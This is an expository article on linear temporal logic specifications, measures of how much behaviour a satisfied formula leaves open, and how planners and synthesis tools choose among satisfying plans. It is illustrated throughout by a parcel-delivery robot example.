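# Behaviour that a satisfied temporal-logic specification leaves open

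## Traces, formulas and satisfaction

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how things unfold over time. Engineers use it to write specifications, which state exactly what a program, robot or other agent must bring about and what it must avoid. Amir Pnueli proposed the logic in 1977 for concurrent programs, whose parts run side by side. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up later. In planning, they have used it to express goals that stretch over time, constraints on the plans themselves, and preferences, according to De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

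A computer can check whether a record of what an agent did satisfies a formula. Usually a great many different records satisfy it, and the formula does not rank them. For example, a robot whose task is to bring a parcel to an office and keep out of a laboratory can meet that specification in full and still break a vase on the way, which the principal (the person or body whose task the agent carries out) may mind very much.

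### From states to traces

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at any moment. The robot example needs five: `delivered` (the parcel is at the office), `in_lab` (the robot is in the laboratory), `vase_broken`, `door_open` and `chair_moved`.

A state is a complete snapshot of the world at one moment, and it may hold much more than five propositions can express, such as the exact angle of the door. A labelling function L maps each state s to L(s), the set of propositions true in s. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, write this as L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states and AP the set of atomic propositions. Five propositions give 2⁵ = 32 possible sets. If two states have the same set, no formula over these propositions can distinguish them. For example, a scratched vase and a perfect one both count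 as not broken.

As the agent acts, the world passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The trace is the sequence of sets L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂) and so on. If the robot waits for one step and then knocks the vase over, the trace begins ∅, ∅, {`vase_broken`}.

### The operators

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019), in *Planning under LTL Environment Specifications*, build LTL from two temporal operators, X and U, and define the others as abbreviations. Write τ for an infinite trace and τᵢ for the set at position i, counting from 0. Then:

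- `p`, for an atomic proposition p, holds at i if p is in τᵢ.
- `¬φ`, `φ ∧ ψ` and `φ ∨ ψ` (not, and, or) have their ordinary meaning at i.
- `X φ` (next) holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- `φ U ψ` (until) holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.
- `F φ` (eventually) abbreviates `true U φ`: φ holds at i or at some later position.
- `G φ` (always) abbreviates `¬F ¬φ`: φ holds at i and at every later position.

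A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. The robot's task is `F delivered ∧ G ¬in_lab`, which means that `delivered` is true at some position and `in_lab` is never true. The formula `¬in_lab U delivered` also requires a delivery, but it only keeps the robot out of the laboratory until then, so a trace in which the robot delivers the parcel and then enters the laboratory satisfies it.

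The language of φ is the set of all traces that satisfy φ. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) defines it as {ρ : ρ ⊨ φ}, where ρ ⊨ φ means that the trace ρ satisfies φ. A trace either belongs to the language or does not. If the principal joins a further formula to φ with ∧, the language stays the same or shrinks, because a trace must then satisfy both formulas.

The logic is "linear" because the truth of a formula depends on one trace at a time. A formula can express that the robot never closes the door, but not that the robot could have closed it. When De Giacomo and Vardi translate a planning problem into formulas, they can state that an action occurs only when its precondition holds, but not that the action is possible whenever its precondition holds, because that concerns runs that may never happen. Computation tree logic, which Shao (2025) surveys alongside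 LTL in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, can express such statements because it has quantifiers over possible futures.

### When the trace ends

LTL describes infinite traces, which suits a server that should run forever. For tasks that end, such as a delivery, many researchers use LTLf, which has the same syntax but describes finite traces, so position i + 1 exists only if i is not the last position.

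De Giacomo and Vardi show that moving from infinite to finite traces can change what a formula means. At the last position of a finite trace, `X φ` is false whatever φ is, because there is no next position; a variant called weak next is true there. Nested operators are also affected. Over infinite traces, `G F at_dock` means that a robot returns to its charging dock infinitely often, while `F G at_dock` means that it eventually stays there forever. Over finite traces the two formulas are equivalent, and both mean that the robot is at the dock at the last position.

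How long a prohibition lasts also depends on whether the formula is read over infinite or finite traces. In LTL, `G ¬in_lab` applies forever after the delivery. In LTLf, it applies only up to the last position of the trace and doesn't constrain what the robot does afterwards. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) write in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* that, under the finite reading, the agent must eventually stop after completing its goal.

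### Safety and liveness

If the robot enters the laboratory at position 3, it has violated `G ¬in_lab` at that point, and nothing it does later can change that. If the robot has stood still for 999 steps, it has not violated `F delivered`, because the delivery may still come at any later step. `G ¬in_lab` is a safety property and `F delivered` is a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and extend a terminating run to an infinite one by repeating its final state. A property P is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside P has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to a sequence in P. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to a sequence in P.

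"Continuation" here means any sequence of states, including physically impossible ones. Suppose the robot drops the parcel down a shaft from which nobody can recover it. No physically possible continuation contains a delivery, but `F delivered` is still a liveness property because impossible continuations also count. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. With "delivered by position 10", a watcher knows at position 10 whether the robot has missed the deadline.

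The robot's whole formula, `F delivered ∧ G ¬in_lab`, is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is not a liveness property because a prefix that contains `in_lab` cannot be extended to satisfy it. It is not a safety property because a robot that stands still for ever violates it, yet every finite prefix of that behaviour can be extended to satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is nonetheless the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses the smallest safety property that contains P, and the liveness property consisting of all sequences except those that lie in that safety property but outside P. For the robot, these are `G ¬in_lab` and `F delivered ∨ F in_lab`, and their intersection is the original formula. The split is not unique, because the simpler liveness property `F delivered` gives the same intersection.

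De Giacomo and Vardi consider the term "liveness" not fully appropriate for finite traces, because a finite run is enough to check `F delivered`. If the trace ends and the parcel has not arrived, the formula is false.

### World model, formula and plan

The world model describes what actions do. In the planning format that Aminof and colleagues use, it consists of true-or-false variables, a condition on the initial state, and actions. Each action has a precondition and one or more possible effects, each of which lists the variables that become true and those that become false. "Broken for good" means only that, in the robot's model, at least one action makes `vase_broken` true and none makes it false again. For the door and the chair, the model has actions that make their variables true and actions that make them false.

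The formula expresses what the principal wants. People can also write world models in LTL, which makes them easy to confuse with goals. Aminof and colleagues give the example `G(R1 ∧ Move → X(R1 ∨ R4))`, meaning that a robot that is in Room 1 and moves will next be in Room 1 or Room 4. This describes the building rather than anything the principal wants. On their account, a formula used as a world model specifies how the environment may respond to the agent, whereas a goal specifies which traces are desirable. Some formulas therefore cannot serve as world models, such as "The agent will eventually perform this action", because the environment cannot guarantee this if the agent declines to act.

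In the world model, a variable omitted from an action's effects keeps its value when the agent takes that action. The formula does not constrain the variables it omits, so they can take any value at any time without affecting whether the formula is satisfied.

In the simplest case, the plan is the sequence of actions the agent takes. A controller, or strategy, is a function from the history so far to the next action, and a policy in machine learning typically maps a state or a history to a probability distribution over actions. If an action can have more than one outcome, a plan may produce several traces. A satisfying plan is one whose possible traces all make the formula true.

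### Reactive synthesis and realizability

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller that satisfies a formula whatever inputs the environment sends. The problem goes back to the logician Alonzo Church, as *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) recounts. In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi divide the atomic propositions into a set 𝒳 that the environment controls and a set 𝒴 that the agent controls. A controller is then a function f: (2^𝒳)* → 2^𝒴, which takes the environment's moves so far and returns the agent's next move. In the version of De Giacomo and colleagues, the agent moves first, and a controller wins if every sequence of moves that can arise under it has a finite prefix that satisfies the LTLf formula.

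A formula is realizable if at least one controller can guarantee it. This is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only one trace that satisfies the formula. Suppose only one corridor leads to the office without crossing the laboratory, and the building's staff can lock it. The formula is satisfiable because in some traces the corridor is open and the robot uses it to deliver. But it is unrealizable because the staff may keep the corridor locked forever, and then no controller can ensure that the robot both delivers and stays out of the laboratory.

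Deciding realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete for both LTL and LTLf, so the known methods need, in the worst case, time that grows as an exponential of an exponential in the length of the formula. De Giacomo and colleagues add that the automata such methods build from LTLf formulas rarely grow doubly exponentially in practice. A positive answer establishes that some controller exists, but not which one a tool will return.

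In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards. For tasks with stages, these rewards are often specified with a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a finite-state machine that reads which propositions are true at each step, changes state accordingly and outputs the reward function that applies. In the paper's running example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and delivering it to an office, but earns nothing if it breaks a decoration on the way, because the designers included this condition in the machine.

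### Four plans for one formula

The parcel robot's principal wrote nothing like this. The formula is `F delivered ∧ G ¬in_lab`, and all five propositions are false at the start. Suppose the model allows only four plans and every action has a single outcome, so each plan has exactly one trace. The robot ends up in the same position in all four, so the comparison omits its position.

DIRECT takes 4 steps and permanently breaks the vase. AROUND takes 6 steps and leaves a door open and a chair out of place. TIDY takes 9 steps. It also opens the door and moves the chair, but it closes the door and returns the chair to its place before delivering. LATE waits for 1,000 steps and then does what DIRECT does.

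If the vase breaks at the second step, the trace of DIRECT is

∅, ∅, {`vase_broken`}, {`vase_broken`}, {`vase_broken`, `delivered`}.

`F delivered` holds because the set at position 4 contains `delivered`, and `G ¬in_lab` holds because none of the five sets contains `in_lab`. The other three plans also meet both conditions. Their routes avoid the laboratory, and `delivered` becomes true at position 6 for AROUND, 9 for TIDY and 1,004 for LATE. `F` sets no deadline, so position 1,004 satisfies it too. All four plans therefore satisfy the formula under LTLf. For LTL, we repeat the last set of each trace forever, as Alpern and Schneider do with runs that terminate. `in_lab` is false in the repeated set, so the four plans satisfy the formula under LTL too.

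| Plan | Length in steps | Lasting changes, apart from the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| DIRECT | 4 | vase broken |
| AROUND | 6 | door open, chair moved |
| TIDY | 9 | none |
| LATE | 1,004 | vase broken |

The right-hand column uses `vase_broken`, `door_open` and `chair_moved`, which neither half of the check read. These are unmentioned variables, which means they belong to the world model but do not occur in the formula.

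## What a satisfied formula leaves open

Whether the vase breaks has no effect on whether `F delivered ∧ G ¬in_lab` holds. A short induction proves the same for any formula and any variable it omits.

### Why unmentioned variables make no difference

Let P be the set of propositions that occur in a formula φ. Two traces τ and τ′ agree on P if they have the same length (or are both infinite) and τᵢ ∩ P = τ′ᵢ ∩ P at every position i. They may differ in any way on propositions outside P. If τ and τ′ agree on P, then at each position φ holds in both traces or in neither.

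Since `∨`, `F` and `G` are abbreviations, the proof needs only the cases below. In each case, we assume that the claim holds for the smaller formulas ψ and χ.

- `p`: this proposition is in P, so it belongs to τᵢ exactly when it belongs to τ′ᵢ.
- `¬ψ` and `ψ ∧ χ`: ψ and χ have the same truth values at i in both traces, so the compound formulas do too.
- `X ψ`: position i + 1 exists in both traces or in neither. If it exists, ψ has the same truth value there in both.
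- `ψ U χ`: suppose that in τ, χ holds at some j ≥ i and ψ holds at every position from i up to but not including j. By assumption the same is true in τ′, with the same j. The argument also works from τ′ to τ.

At position 0, the claim means that τ and τ′ both satisfy φ or both fail it.

A formula can mention a variable without constraining it. For example, `F delivered ∧ G (door_open ∨ ¬door_open)` mentions the door, but as long as delivery eventually happens, it is satisfied whether the door is open or closed at any given step.

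The trace of DIRECT has five positions. With five propositions, that makes 25 truth values, so there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible traces of that length. If the values of `delivered` and `in_lab` are fixed at all five positions, the other three propositions still have 3 × 5 = 15 free values. So 2¹⁵ = 32,768 traces fit each pattern of the two fixed propositions, and the formula holds on all of them or on none. The traces that fit DIRECT's pattern include its own, one in which the vase stays whole, and one in which the vase breaks and mends itself at alternate steps.

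A pattern satisfies the robot's formula if `in_lab` is false throughout and `delivered` is true at least once. There are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 such patterns, which gives 31 × 32,768 = 1,015,808 satisfying traces, about 3% of the total.

Most of these are physically impossible. In the robot's world model, everything starts out false and a broken vase stays broken, so the vase has only five possible histories over five positions. It breaks at position 1, 2, 3 or 4, or never. The door and the chair have at most 2⁴ = 16 histories each, so at most 5 × 16 × 16 = 1,280 of the 32,768 combinations are possible. The actions rule out more, since the robot cannot open a door from the far end of the building. In the small example with four plans, the model allows four traces.

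The agent can choose only among traces that satisfy the formula and that the world model allows. A principal who reads the formula alone cannot tell how large this set of traces is.

### Kinds of freedom

A satisfied formula can leave open the timing of events as well as the values of variables it doesn't mention. For example, `F delivered` holds for both LATE and DIRECT. A principal who cares when the parcel arrives can set a deadline with a bounded operator such as `F≤10` ("within 10 steps"), but the robot may still take all ten. Graepler, following work by Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, replaces the yes-or-no answer with a value between 0 and 1, which can depend on how much of a specification a system satisfies or on when it satisfies it.

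Formulas also tend to leave open how often something happens. `F at_dock` requires at least one visit to the charging dock but sets no maximum. `G F at_dock` requires infinitely many visits but does not limit the time between them. *Asymptotic behaviour in temporal logic* (Asarin, Blockelet and colleagues) gives a sequence in which the robot starts at the dock and returns after one step away, then after two, then after three, and so on. This satisfies `G F at_dock` even though the gaps grow without limit. *Counting LTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2010) extends the logic so that a formula can specify how many states along a path satisfy a subformula.

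A finite trace can be enough to satisfy a formula, which then places no restriction on later behaviour. Finkbeiner and Torfah (2018), in *The Density of Linear-time Properties*, call a finite trace a good prefix of a formula if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula. For `¬in_lab U delivered`, any trace in which the robot delivers the parcel to the office without having entered the laboratory is a good prefix. The robot may then enter the laboratory, break the vase or carry the parcel away again. The formula `F delivered ∧ G ¬in_lab` has no good prefix over infinite traces, because the robot could always enter the laboratory later. After the delivery, however, it forbids only entering the laboratory. The robot may still take the parcel back, since `F delivered` requires the parcel to be at the office only at some position in the trace. `F G delivered` would require it to stay there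 from some position onward.

Finally, the formula leaves open how the system does something and what resources it uses. `F delivered` holds whether the robot sets the parcel down or throws it, and whether it uses 2% of its battery or 90%. If the model has no proposition that records how the parcel was delivered, no formula over its propositions can forbid the rough delivery. The principal can add a proposition such as `battery_low`, but it only distinguishes battery levels above one threshold from those below it. In *Formally reasoning about quality* (2016), Almagor, Boker and Kupferman argue that rich systems justify quantitative specifications, because under ordinary correctness a system either satisfies its specification or does not. *Linear Temporal Logic for Regular Cost Functions* proposes a version of LTL that could bound, for instance, how many times a program stores something in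 memory.

### Counting satisfying traces

One way to measure the freedom a formula leaves is to calculate the share of all traces of a given length that satisfy it. *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (2018) defines such a measure, from 0 to 1, in which every satisfying trace counts equally.

For a single proposition p, there are 2ᵀ traces with T positions, and p is false at every position in exactly one of them. `F p` therefore holds on a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵀ of the traces, and `G ¬p` holds on the remaining 2⁻ᵀ. At T = 5, these fractions are 31/32 and 1/32. At T = 20, `G ¬p` holds on about one trace in a million, and `F p` holds on all the others.

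Adding k variables that the formula doesn't mention multiplies both the number of satisfying traces and the total number of traces by 2ᵏᵀ, so the share of traces that satisfy the formula doesn't change. For the robot's formula at T = 5, that share is 31/32 × 1/32 = 31/1,024, and it would be the same if the model contained a thousand more things that the robot could damage.

For infinite traces, Finkbeiner and Torfah count lassos. A lasso is a finite sequence u followed by a finite sequence v that repeats forever, and its length n is the combined length of u and v. A formula's density is the limit, as n grows, of the share of lassos of length n that satisfy it. They prove that this limit exists for every LTL formula. If ψ is a non-trivial condition on a fixed number of steps, `F ψ` and `G F ψ` have density 1, while `G ψ` and `F G ψ` have density 0.

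The probability that a random trace satisfies an until formula can lie strictly between 0 and 1. Finkbeiner and Torfah give 2/3 for `a U b`, which is easy to check. At the first position, b is true with probability 1/2, which satisfies the formula. With probability 1/4 both a and b are false, and the formula fails. With probability 1/4 only a is true, and the same cases apply at the next position. The probability d of satisfaction therefore obeys d = 1/2 + d/4, so d = 2/3.

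The formula `¬in_lab U delivered` has this shape, so its density is 2/3. The density of `F delivered ∧ G ¬in_lab` is 0, because `G ¬in_lab` alone has density 0.

If the environment also makes moves, the agent chooses between controllers rather than single traces. Torfah and Zimmermann (2014), in *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, consider counting both. Either no controller satisfies a formula or infinitely many do, so they count only controllers up to a chosen size, representing each as a tree that branches on the environment's inputs. They suggest using this count to judge how much freedom a specification leaves an implementer, and how much of that freedom a new requirement would remove.

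Exact counting takes a lot of computation. For safety formulas, Torfah and Zimmermann cite algorithms whose running time is linear in the size bound, but doubly exponential in the length of the formula for counting lassos and triply exponential for counting trees. They consider this tolerable in practice because specifications are usually short and models large.

### Entropy

Density does not distinguish well between prohibitions. *Entropy and temporal specifications* (Asarin, Bockelet and colleagues, 2016) considers a system with propositions p and q, and compares `G p` with the requirement that p holds at least once in every 100 steps. A random infinite trace satisfies either requirement with probability 0, although the second is far less restrictive.

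Entropy is one proposed measure of how much behaviour a satisfied formula leaves open. It is roughly the number of binary choices that remain at each step. Let N(n) be the number of different length-n prefixes of traces that satisfy the formula. The entropy is the limit (strictly, the limit superior) of log₂ N(n) / n as n grows. Without any requirement, the system with p and q has an entropy of 2 bits per step. `G p` reduces this to 1 bit, which comes entirely from q because the formula doesn't mention it. The requirement about every 100 steps leaves more than 1.99 bits.

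Each additional variable that the formula doesn't mention doubles the number of possibilities at every step, which multiplies N(n) by 2ⁿ and adds exactly one bit per step. For the robot, before the world model rules anything out, `G ¬in_lab` permits 16 of the 32 possible sets at each position. This gives 4 bits, one each for the vase, the door, the chair and `delivered`.

Adding `F delivered` leaves the entropy at 4 bits, because a delivery can still follow any prefix in which the robot has stayed out of the laboratory. By this measure, requiring a delivery doesn't reduce the robot's freedom. Asarin and colleagues state the general rule that if we split a formula into a safety property and a liveness property, only the safety property affects the entropy.

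Adding a deadline to a formula can lower its entropy slightly or reduce it to zero. With a single proposition p, `G F p` has an entropy of 1 bit. If p must recur within every t steps, the entropy is below 1 but approaches it as t grows. `F G p` also has an entropy of 1 bit, since p can begin to hold forever after any prefix. But if p must begin to hold forever within t steps, the entropy is 0 for every t, because the value of p is fixed after step t.

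Asarin and colleagues measure the entropy of a system's traces that satisfy the formula, which is the freedom that the world model allows. In the parcel robot's world, a vase that can break only once has n + 1 possible histories over n steps. Since log₂(n + 1) / n tends to 0, the vase adds nothing to the long-run entropy, while a door that the robot can keep opening and closing may add up to one bit per step. The principal would probably care more about the vase than the door.

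### Hausdorff dimension

Logicians usually call one formula weaker than another if every trace that satisfies the stronger formula also satisfies the weaker one. Many pairs cannot be ranked this way. *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2018) gives the example of `G (a ∧ b)` and `G c`. Neither implies the other, but of the 8 possible truth assignments to `a`, `b` and `c` at each step, `G (a ∧ b)` permits 2 and `G c` permits 4.

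They study GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which synthesis is comparatively fast. A GR(1) specification has the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system guarantees the following", where both sides consist of initial conditions, invariants (`G`) and fairness conditions (`G F`). They rank assumptions by Hausdorff dimension, a measure of size from fractal geometry, on a scale from 0 to 1. For invariants, it equals the entropy divided by the number of propositions, which gives 1/3 for `G (a ∧ b)` and 2/3 for `G c`.

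The two measures can differ for other formulas. On the same scale, `F G a` over the single proposition `a` has entropy 1 and Hausdorff dimension 0. The dimension measures only the choice that remains once a trace has settled into the behaviour that makes the formula true, which here means that `a` holds at every step.

A fairness condition by itself always has dimension 1, however demanding it is, so Cavezza and colleagues add a second number, the dimension of the set of traces that the fairness conditions exclude. A higher second number means a stronger condition. They tested the pair on a lift controller for three floors, where bᵢ means that someone is pressing the button on floor i:

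| Assumption added | Dimension | Dimension of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| `G F (b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ b₃)` | 0.7925 | 0.5 |
| `G F (b₂ ∨ b₃)` | 0.7925 | 0.5975 |
| `G F b₁` | 0.7925 | 0.695 |

Neither `G F b₁` nor `G F (b₂ ∨ b₃)` implies the other, but by the second number `G F (b₂ ∨ b₃)` is weaker. This fits with it leaving a choice of button.

The measure can fail to distinguish between formulas that describe irreversible changes. Cavezza and colleagues point out that `G stop` and `G (stop → X stop)` both have dimension 0, although the second also permits traces in which the system never stops or stops late. The rule that a broken vase stays broken has the same form as the second formula.

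None of these measures reflects how much a difference matters. A variable for whether a chair is out of place counts as much as one for whether the building is on fire, if both can change equally freely. The measures are useful for comparing specifications, but the size of a value does not by itself indicate how dangerous the permitted behaviour is.

### The case for leaving freedom

A principal might conclude that a good specification should leave as little open as possible. There are good reasons not to.

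A controller that guarantees φ also guarantees every formula weaker than φ, so weakening a goal can make it realizable but never unrealizable. The robot's delivery goal is unrealizable in the building whose staff can lock the only permitted corridor. Suppose the principal instead requires a delivery only if the corridor is open infinitely often, and one open step is enough for the robot to get through. Then a robot that waits at the entrance can guarantee the weaker goal.

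Weaker assumptions about the environment make the controller's task harder, because it must handle more possible behaviour, but they also let it work in more environments. Cavezza and colleagues say that engineers generally prefer weaker assumptions for this reason.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) illustrates the benefit of weakening an assumption instead of dropping it. Its example is an arbiter, a component that grants two devices access to a shared bus. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices access at once, and grant nothing while it is inactive. The specification assumes that the arbiter is always active, `G a`, but in operation it is inactive at the first step. An earlier repair method dropped both this assumption and the guarantee about inactivity. Replacing `G a` with the weaker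 `G F a`, which requires only that the arbiter always becomes active again, keeps every guarantee, and the specification is still realizable.

Leaving variables out also makes a goal easier to reuse. The truth of the parcel formula depends only on `delivered` and `in_lab`, so the principal can use it unchanged in a building with any number of vases.

Extra requirements can also remove the best plans. Suppose the parcel robot's principal, worried about draughts, adds `G ¬door_open`. AROUND and TIDY both open the door, so only DIRECT and LATE remain, and both break the vase. If the principal then adds `G ¬vase_broken`, no plan is left. Requiring that nothing else change at any step would also rule out every plan. The original formula allowed TIDY, which leaves no lasting change apart from the delivery.

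This argument has a limit, since the weakest formula is `true`, which every controller satisfies. Georgescu and colleagues note that replacing all assumptions and guarantees with `true` would formally solve their repair problem, but they dismiss this solution as uninformative. Between two repairs with equivalent assumptions, they prefer the one with stronger guarantees.

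## How planners and synthesis tools choose

Given `F delivered ∧ G ¬in_lab`, a planner returns one of the robot's four plans, any of which is correct. Aminof and colleagues define planning as deciding whether some strategy enforces the goal and returning one if it exists. A tie-breaking rule is whatever makes a tool return one satisfying plan rather than another. The user sometimes sets this rule as an option, but it is often a by-product of the algorithm, such as the order in which the code tries actions.

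The way a tool poses the problem can narrow the choice of strategies. To plan with assumptions about the environment, a tool can synthesise a strategy for the formula `EnvSpec → Goal`. Aminof and colleagues prove that this finds a strategy whenever one exists, but that the two problems differ. The original problem only requires the strategy to reach the goal when the environment follows a strategy that guarantees `EnvSpec`. The implication also requires it to reach the goal when the environment follows no such strategy but happens to satisfy `EnvSpec` during the run. A tool that uses the implication therefore never returns strategies that meet only the first requirement.

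### Forward search

A forward planner starts from the initial state and tries out actions in the world model. It runs an automaton alongside to track the formula. For the robot's task under LTLf, the automaton needs three states: "not yet delivered", "delivered" and "has entered the laboratory". The search abandons any branch on which the robot enters the laboratory and can stop as soon as the robot has delivered.

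Suppose the planner searches depth-first, following one branch to its end before trying another, and stops at the first solution. In the four-plan model, the robot can begin by waiting, taking the direct route or heading for the door. If the action list puts waiting first, the planner returns LATE, the only plan that begins with waiting. If the direct route is first, it returns DIRECT. If heading for the door is first, it returns AROUND or TIDY, depending on whether it later tries delivering or tidying up first. Reordering the list can therefore produce any of the four plans from the same formula and world model.

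Most practical planners use a heuristic, which estimates how far each state is from the goal. Closing a door doesn't bring the parcel any closer to the office, so a search that always expands the state that seems closest to the goal will probably find DIRECT or AROUND before TIDY.

Cost-optimal search returns a plan with the lowest total cost. The best-known algorithm, A*, repeatedly extends the partial plan with the smallest g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. If h never overestimates, the first complete plan that A* selects for extension has the lowest possible cost. When nobody specifies costs, planners usually count every action as 1, so the lowest-cost plan is the one with the fewest actions.

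The robot's plans then have costs of 4, 6, 9 and 1,004. The planner returns DIRECT, in which the robot breaks the vase, because breaking it adds nothing to the cost and going around it adds 2. The principal can change this result by choosing the costs deliberately. Even then, several plans may share the lowest cost. If another four-step route broke a mirror instead of the vase, the order of the search queue would determine which one the robot broke.

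### Games and the nearest goal

When the environment also makes moves, many tools treat synthesis as a game. *Dissecting ltlsynt*, by Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues, describes one such tool, ltlsynt, which translates the formula into a deterministic automaton and the automaton into a game. In this game, the environment picks the inputs and the controller picks the outputs. If the controller has a winning strategy, ltlsynt turns that strategy into a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and the latest input.

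The standard way to solve the game for a goal such as `F delivered` is to work backwards from the goal. Level 0 contains the states in which the parcel is at the office. Level 1 contains the other states from which the controller can force the game into level 0 in one move. Level 2 contains the remaining states from which it can force the game into level 0 or 1 in one move, and so on. The strategy always picks a move that leads to a lower level, so from level k the controller reaches the goal in at most k moves, whatever the environment does.

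In the robot's game, the solver first removes the moves that lead into the laboratory. The start is then at level 4. Setting off along the direct route leads to level 3, heading for the door leads to level 5, and waiting leads to level 1,003, so the strategy follows DIRECT. If a robot has several recurring goals, as in `G F at_dock ∧ G F at_office`, a typical strategy moves down the levels towards one goal and then switches to the next.

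For arbitrary LTL formulas, tools use parity games. In the lecture notes *Reactive Synthesis*, each state of such a game has a number, and the controller wins if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even. According to its documentation, Spot's *ltlsynt* solves parity games with Zielonka's recursive algorithm. This algorithm repeatedly computes levels like those above, so parts of its strategies also head for the nearest target.

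A different algorithm may find a different winning strategy for the same game. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers of the synthesis tool Strix replaced its game-solving algorithm in 2021. Such an update can change the controller that a user receives for the same specification.

### Bounded synthesis and the fewest states

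Game-based synthesis may produce a larger controller than necessary. Bounded synthesis searches for a controller with at most n states and raises n until one exists, which yields the smallest possible number of states. *Reactive Synthesis* explains how this works:

1. The tool builds an automaton that can visit certain "bad" states infinitely often on exactly those traces that violate the formula.
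2. It introduces true-or-false variables for the transitions and outputs of an unknown machine with n states.
3. It introduces further variables that give a number to each reachable pair of a machine state and an automaton state. The number may never fall along a run and must rise whenever the automaton visits a bad state. This is possible only if no run visits bad states infinitely often.
4. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a propositional formula true, either finds a machine or shows that none of this size exists.

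The lecture notes illustrate the range of solutions with an arbiter that must eventually grant the requests of two clients but never grant both at once. One controller issues a grant only if there is an open request. Another always grants access to one client and switches when the other makes a request. The second controller needs only two states, one for each client, while the first needs more. One state is not enough, because if both clients kept making requests, a one-state machine would make the same choice every time. Minimising states therefore rules out the first controller but still allows a two-state machine that alternates grants regardless of requests.

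A machine with few states can still have exponentially many cycles. *Reactive Synthesis* describes bounded cycle synthesis, which limits both the number of states and the number of cycles, and so produces controllers with a simpler structure.

Other tools limit how often the automaton may visit bad states instead of limiting the size of the machine. This limits how long a controller can put off a liveness goal. In the robot's task, every step without a delivery counts as such a visit, so the smallest bound that works allows only DIRECT. Small bounds often suffice in practice. Jacobs and colleagues cite results for Acacia bonsai on 667 benchmarks, of which 546 needed a bound of 2 and none needed more than 8.

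Whether counting controller states separates the robot's plans depends on what the controller can observe. If it has no sensors and works through a list of actions, it needs one state per step and one more for waiting afterwards, so DIRECT needs 5 states, AROUND 7, TIDY 10 and LATE 1,005. If it can observe the full state of the world, one state is enough for DIRECT, AROUND or TIDY, provided that the plan never passes through the same world state twice. Which of the three is produced then depends on the SAT solver.

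### Default values in solvers

Some planners also use SAT solvers. They create a variable for each proposition at each step, such as `vase_broken` at step 2, and encode the world model and the goal over T steps. If the solver finds no solution, the planner increases T. For the robot, the first T with a solution is 4, and the only solution is DIRECT. DIRECT, AROUND and TIDY are all solutions if the user instead fixes T at 9 and lets the robot stand idle after delivering.

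A typical SAT solver guesses a value for one variable, works out the consequences and backtracks if it finds a contradiction. By default, MiniSat tries false first and CaDiCaL tries true first. If the first guess is for `vase_broken` at step 9, guessing false leaves AROUND and TIDY, while guessing true leaves only DIRECT. If the modeller had used `vase_intact` instead, the same defaults would have had the opposite effects. Solvers also choose which variable to guess next, often based on recent contradictions, so a principal can hardly predict the plan from the formula.

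SMT solvers extend this approach to numbers and other kinds of data. If the constraints leave a variable free, the solver may omit it from its answer, and a tool that needs a value typically fills in a default such as 0 or false. A default of 0 is harmless for a motor speed, where 0 means "stopped", but may be dangerous for a pressure limit if 0 means "no limit".

### Outputs the formula leaves free

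Suppose the robot's controller also operates a horn, which doesn't appear in the formula. Engineers call such an output a "don't care". *Practical Synthesis of Reactive Systems from LTL Specifications via Parity Games* (2019), which presents Strix, gives each output of a Mealy machine the value 0, 1 or ?, where ? means the tool may set the output to 0 or 1.

Tools commonly use this freedom to shrink the controller. In *Dissecting ltlsynt*, Renkin and colleagues consider the formula `a ↔ F x`, where a is an input and x an output. It requires x to be true at some point if a is true at the start, and to stay false otherwise. A controller could copy the first value of a and keep x at that value forever. The small circuit in their example instead keeps x true until a first becomes false, and false from then on. If a is true for only the first step, x stays true forever under the copying controller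 but for only one step in the small circuit. Renkin and colleagues aim for few gates and latches (one-bit memory cells), a goal unrelated to how long x should hold.

The same group's *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (2022) shows how a tool can merge states by choosing values for free outputs. Suppose that in state A the horn may be on or off, that in state B it must be on, and that the two states otherwise behave alike. Ordinary bisimulation reduction merges only states that permit exactly the same behaviour, so it keeps both. "Bisimulation with output assignment" redirects every transition into A to B. The smaller machine produces only behaviour that the original machine allowed, but the horn now always sounds in situations where it could have been silent. Spot's documentation lists this method as ltlsynt's default.

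A slower method uses a SAT solver to find the fewest states. This problem is NP-complete when outputs are free, whereas efficient algorithms exist for machines whose outputs are all fixed. Renkin and colleagues compared the methods on 634 machines, of which 314 had more states than necessary:

| Method | Average size relative to the original, all machines | The 314 reducible machines |
|---|---|---|
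| Ordinary bisimulation | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Bisimulation with output assignment | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| SAT-based minimisation | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Ordinary bisimulation preserves every choice the machine allows. The additional savings in the other two rows come from fixing outputs that the specification left open.

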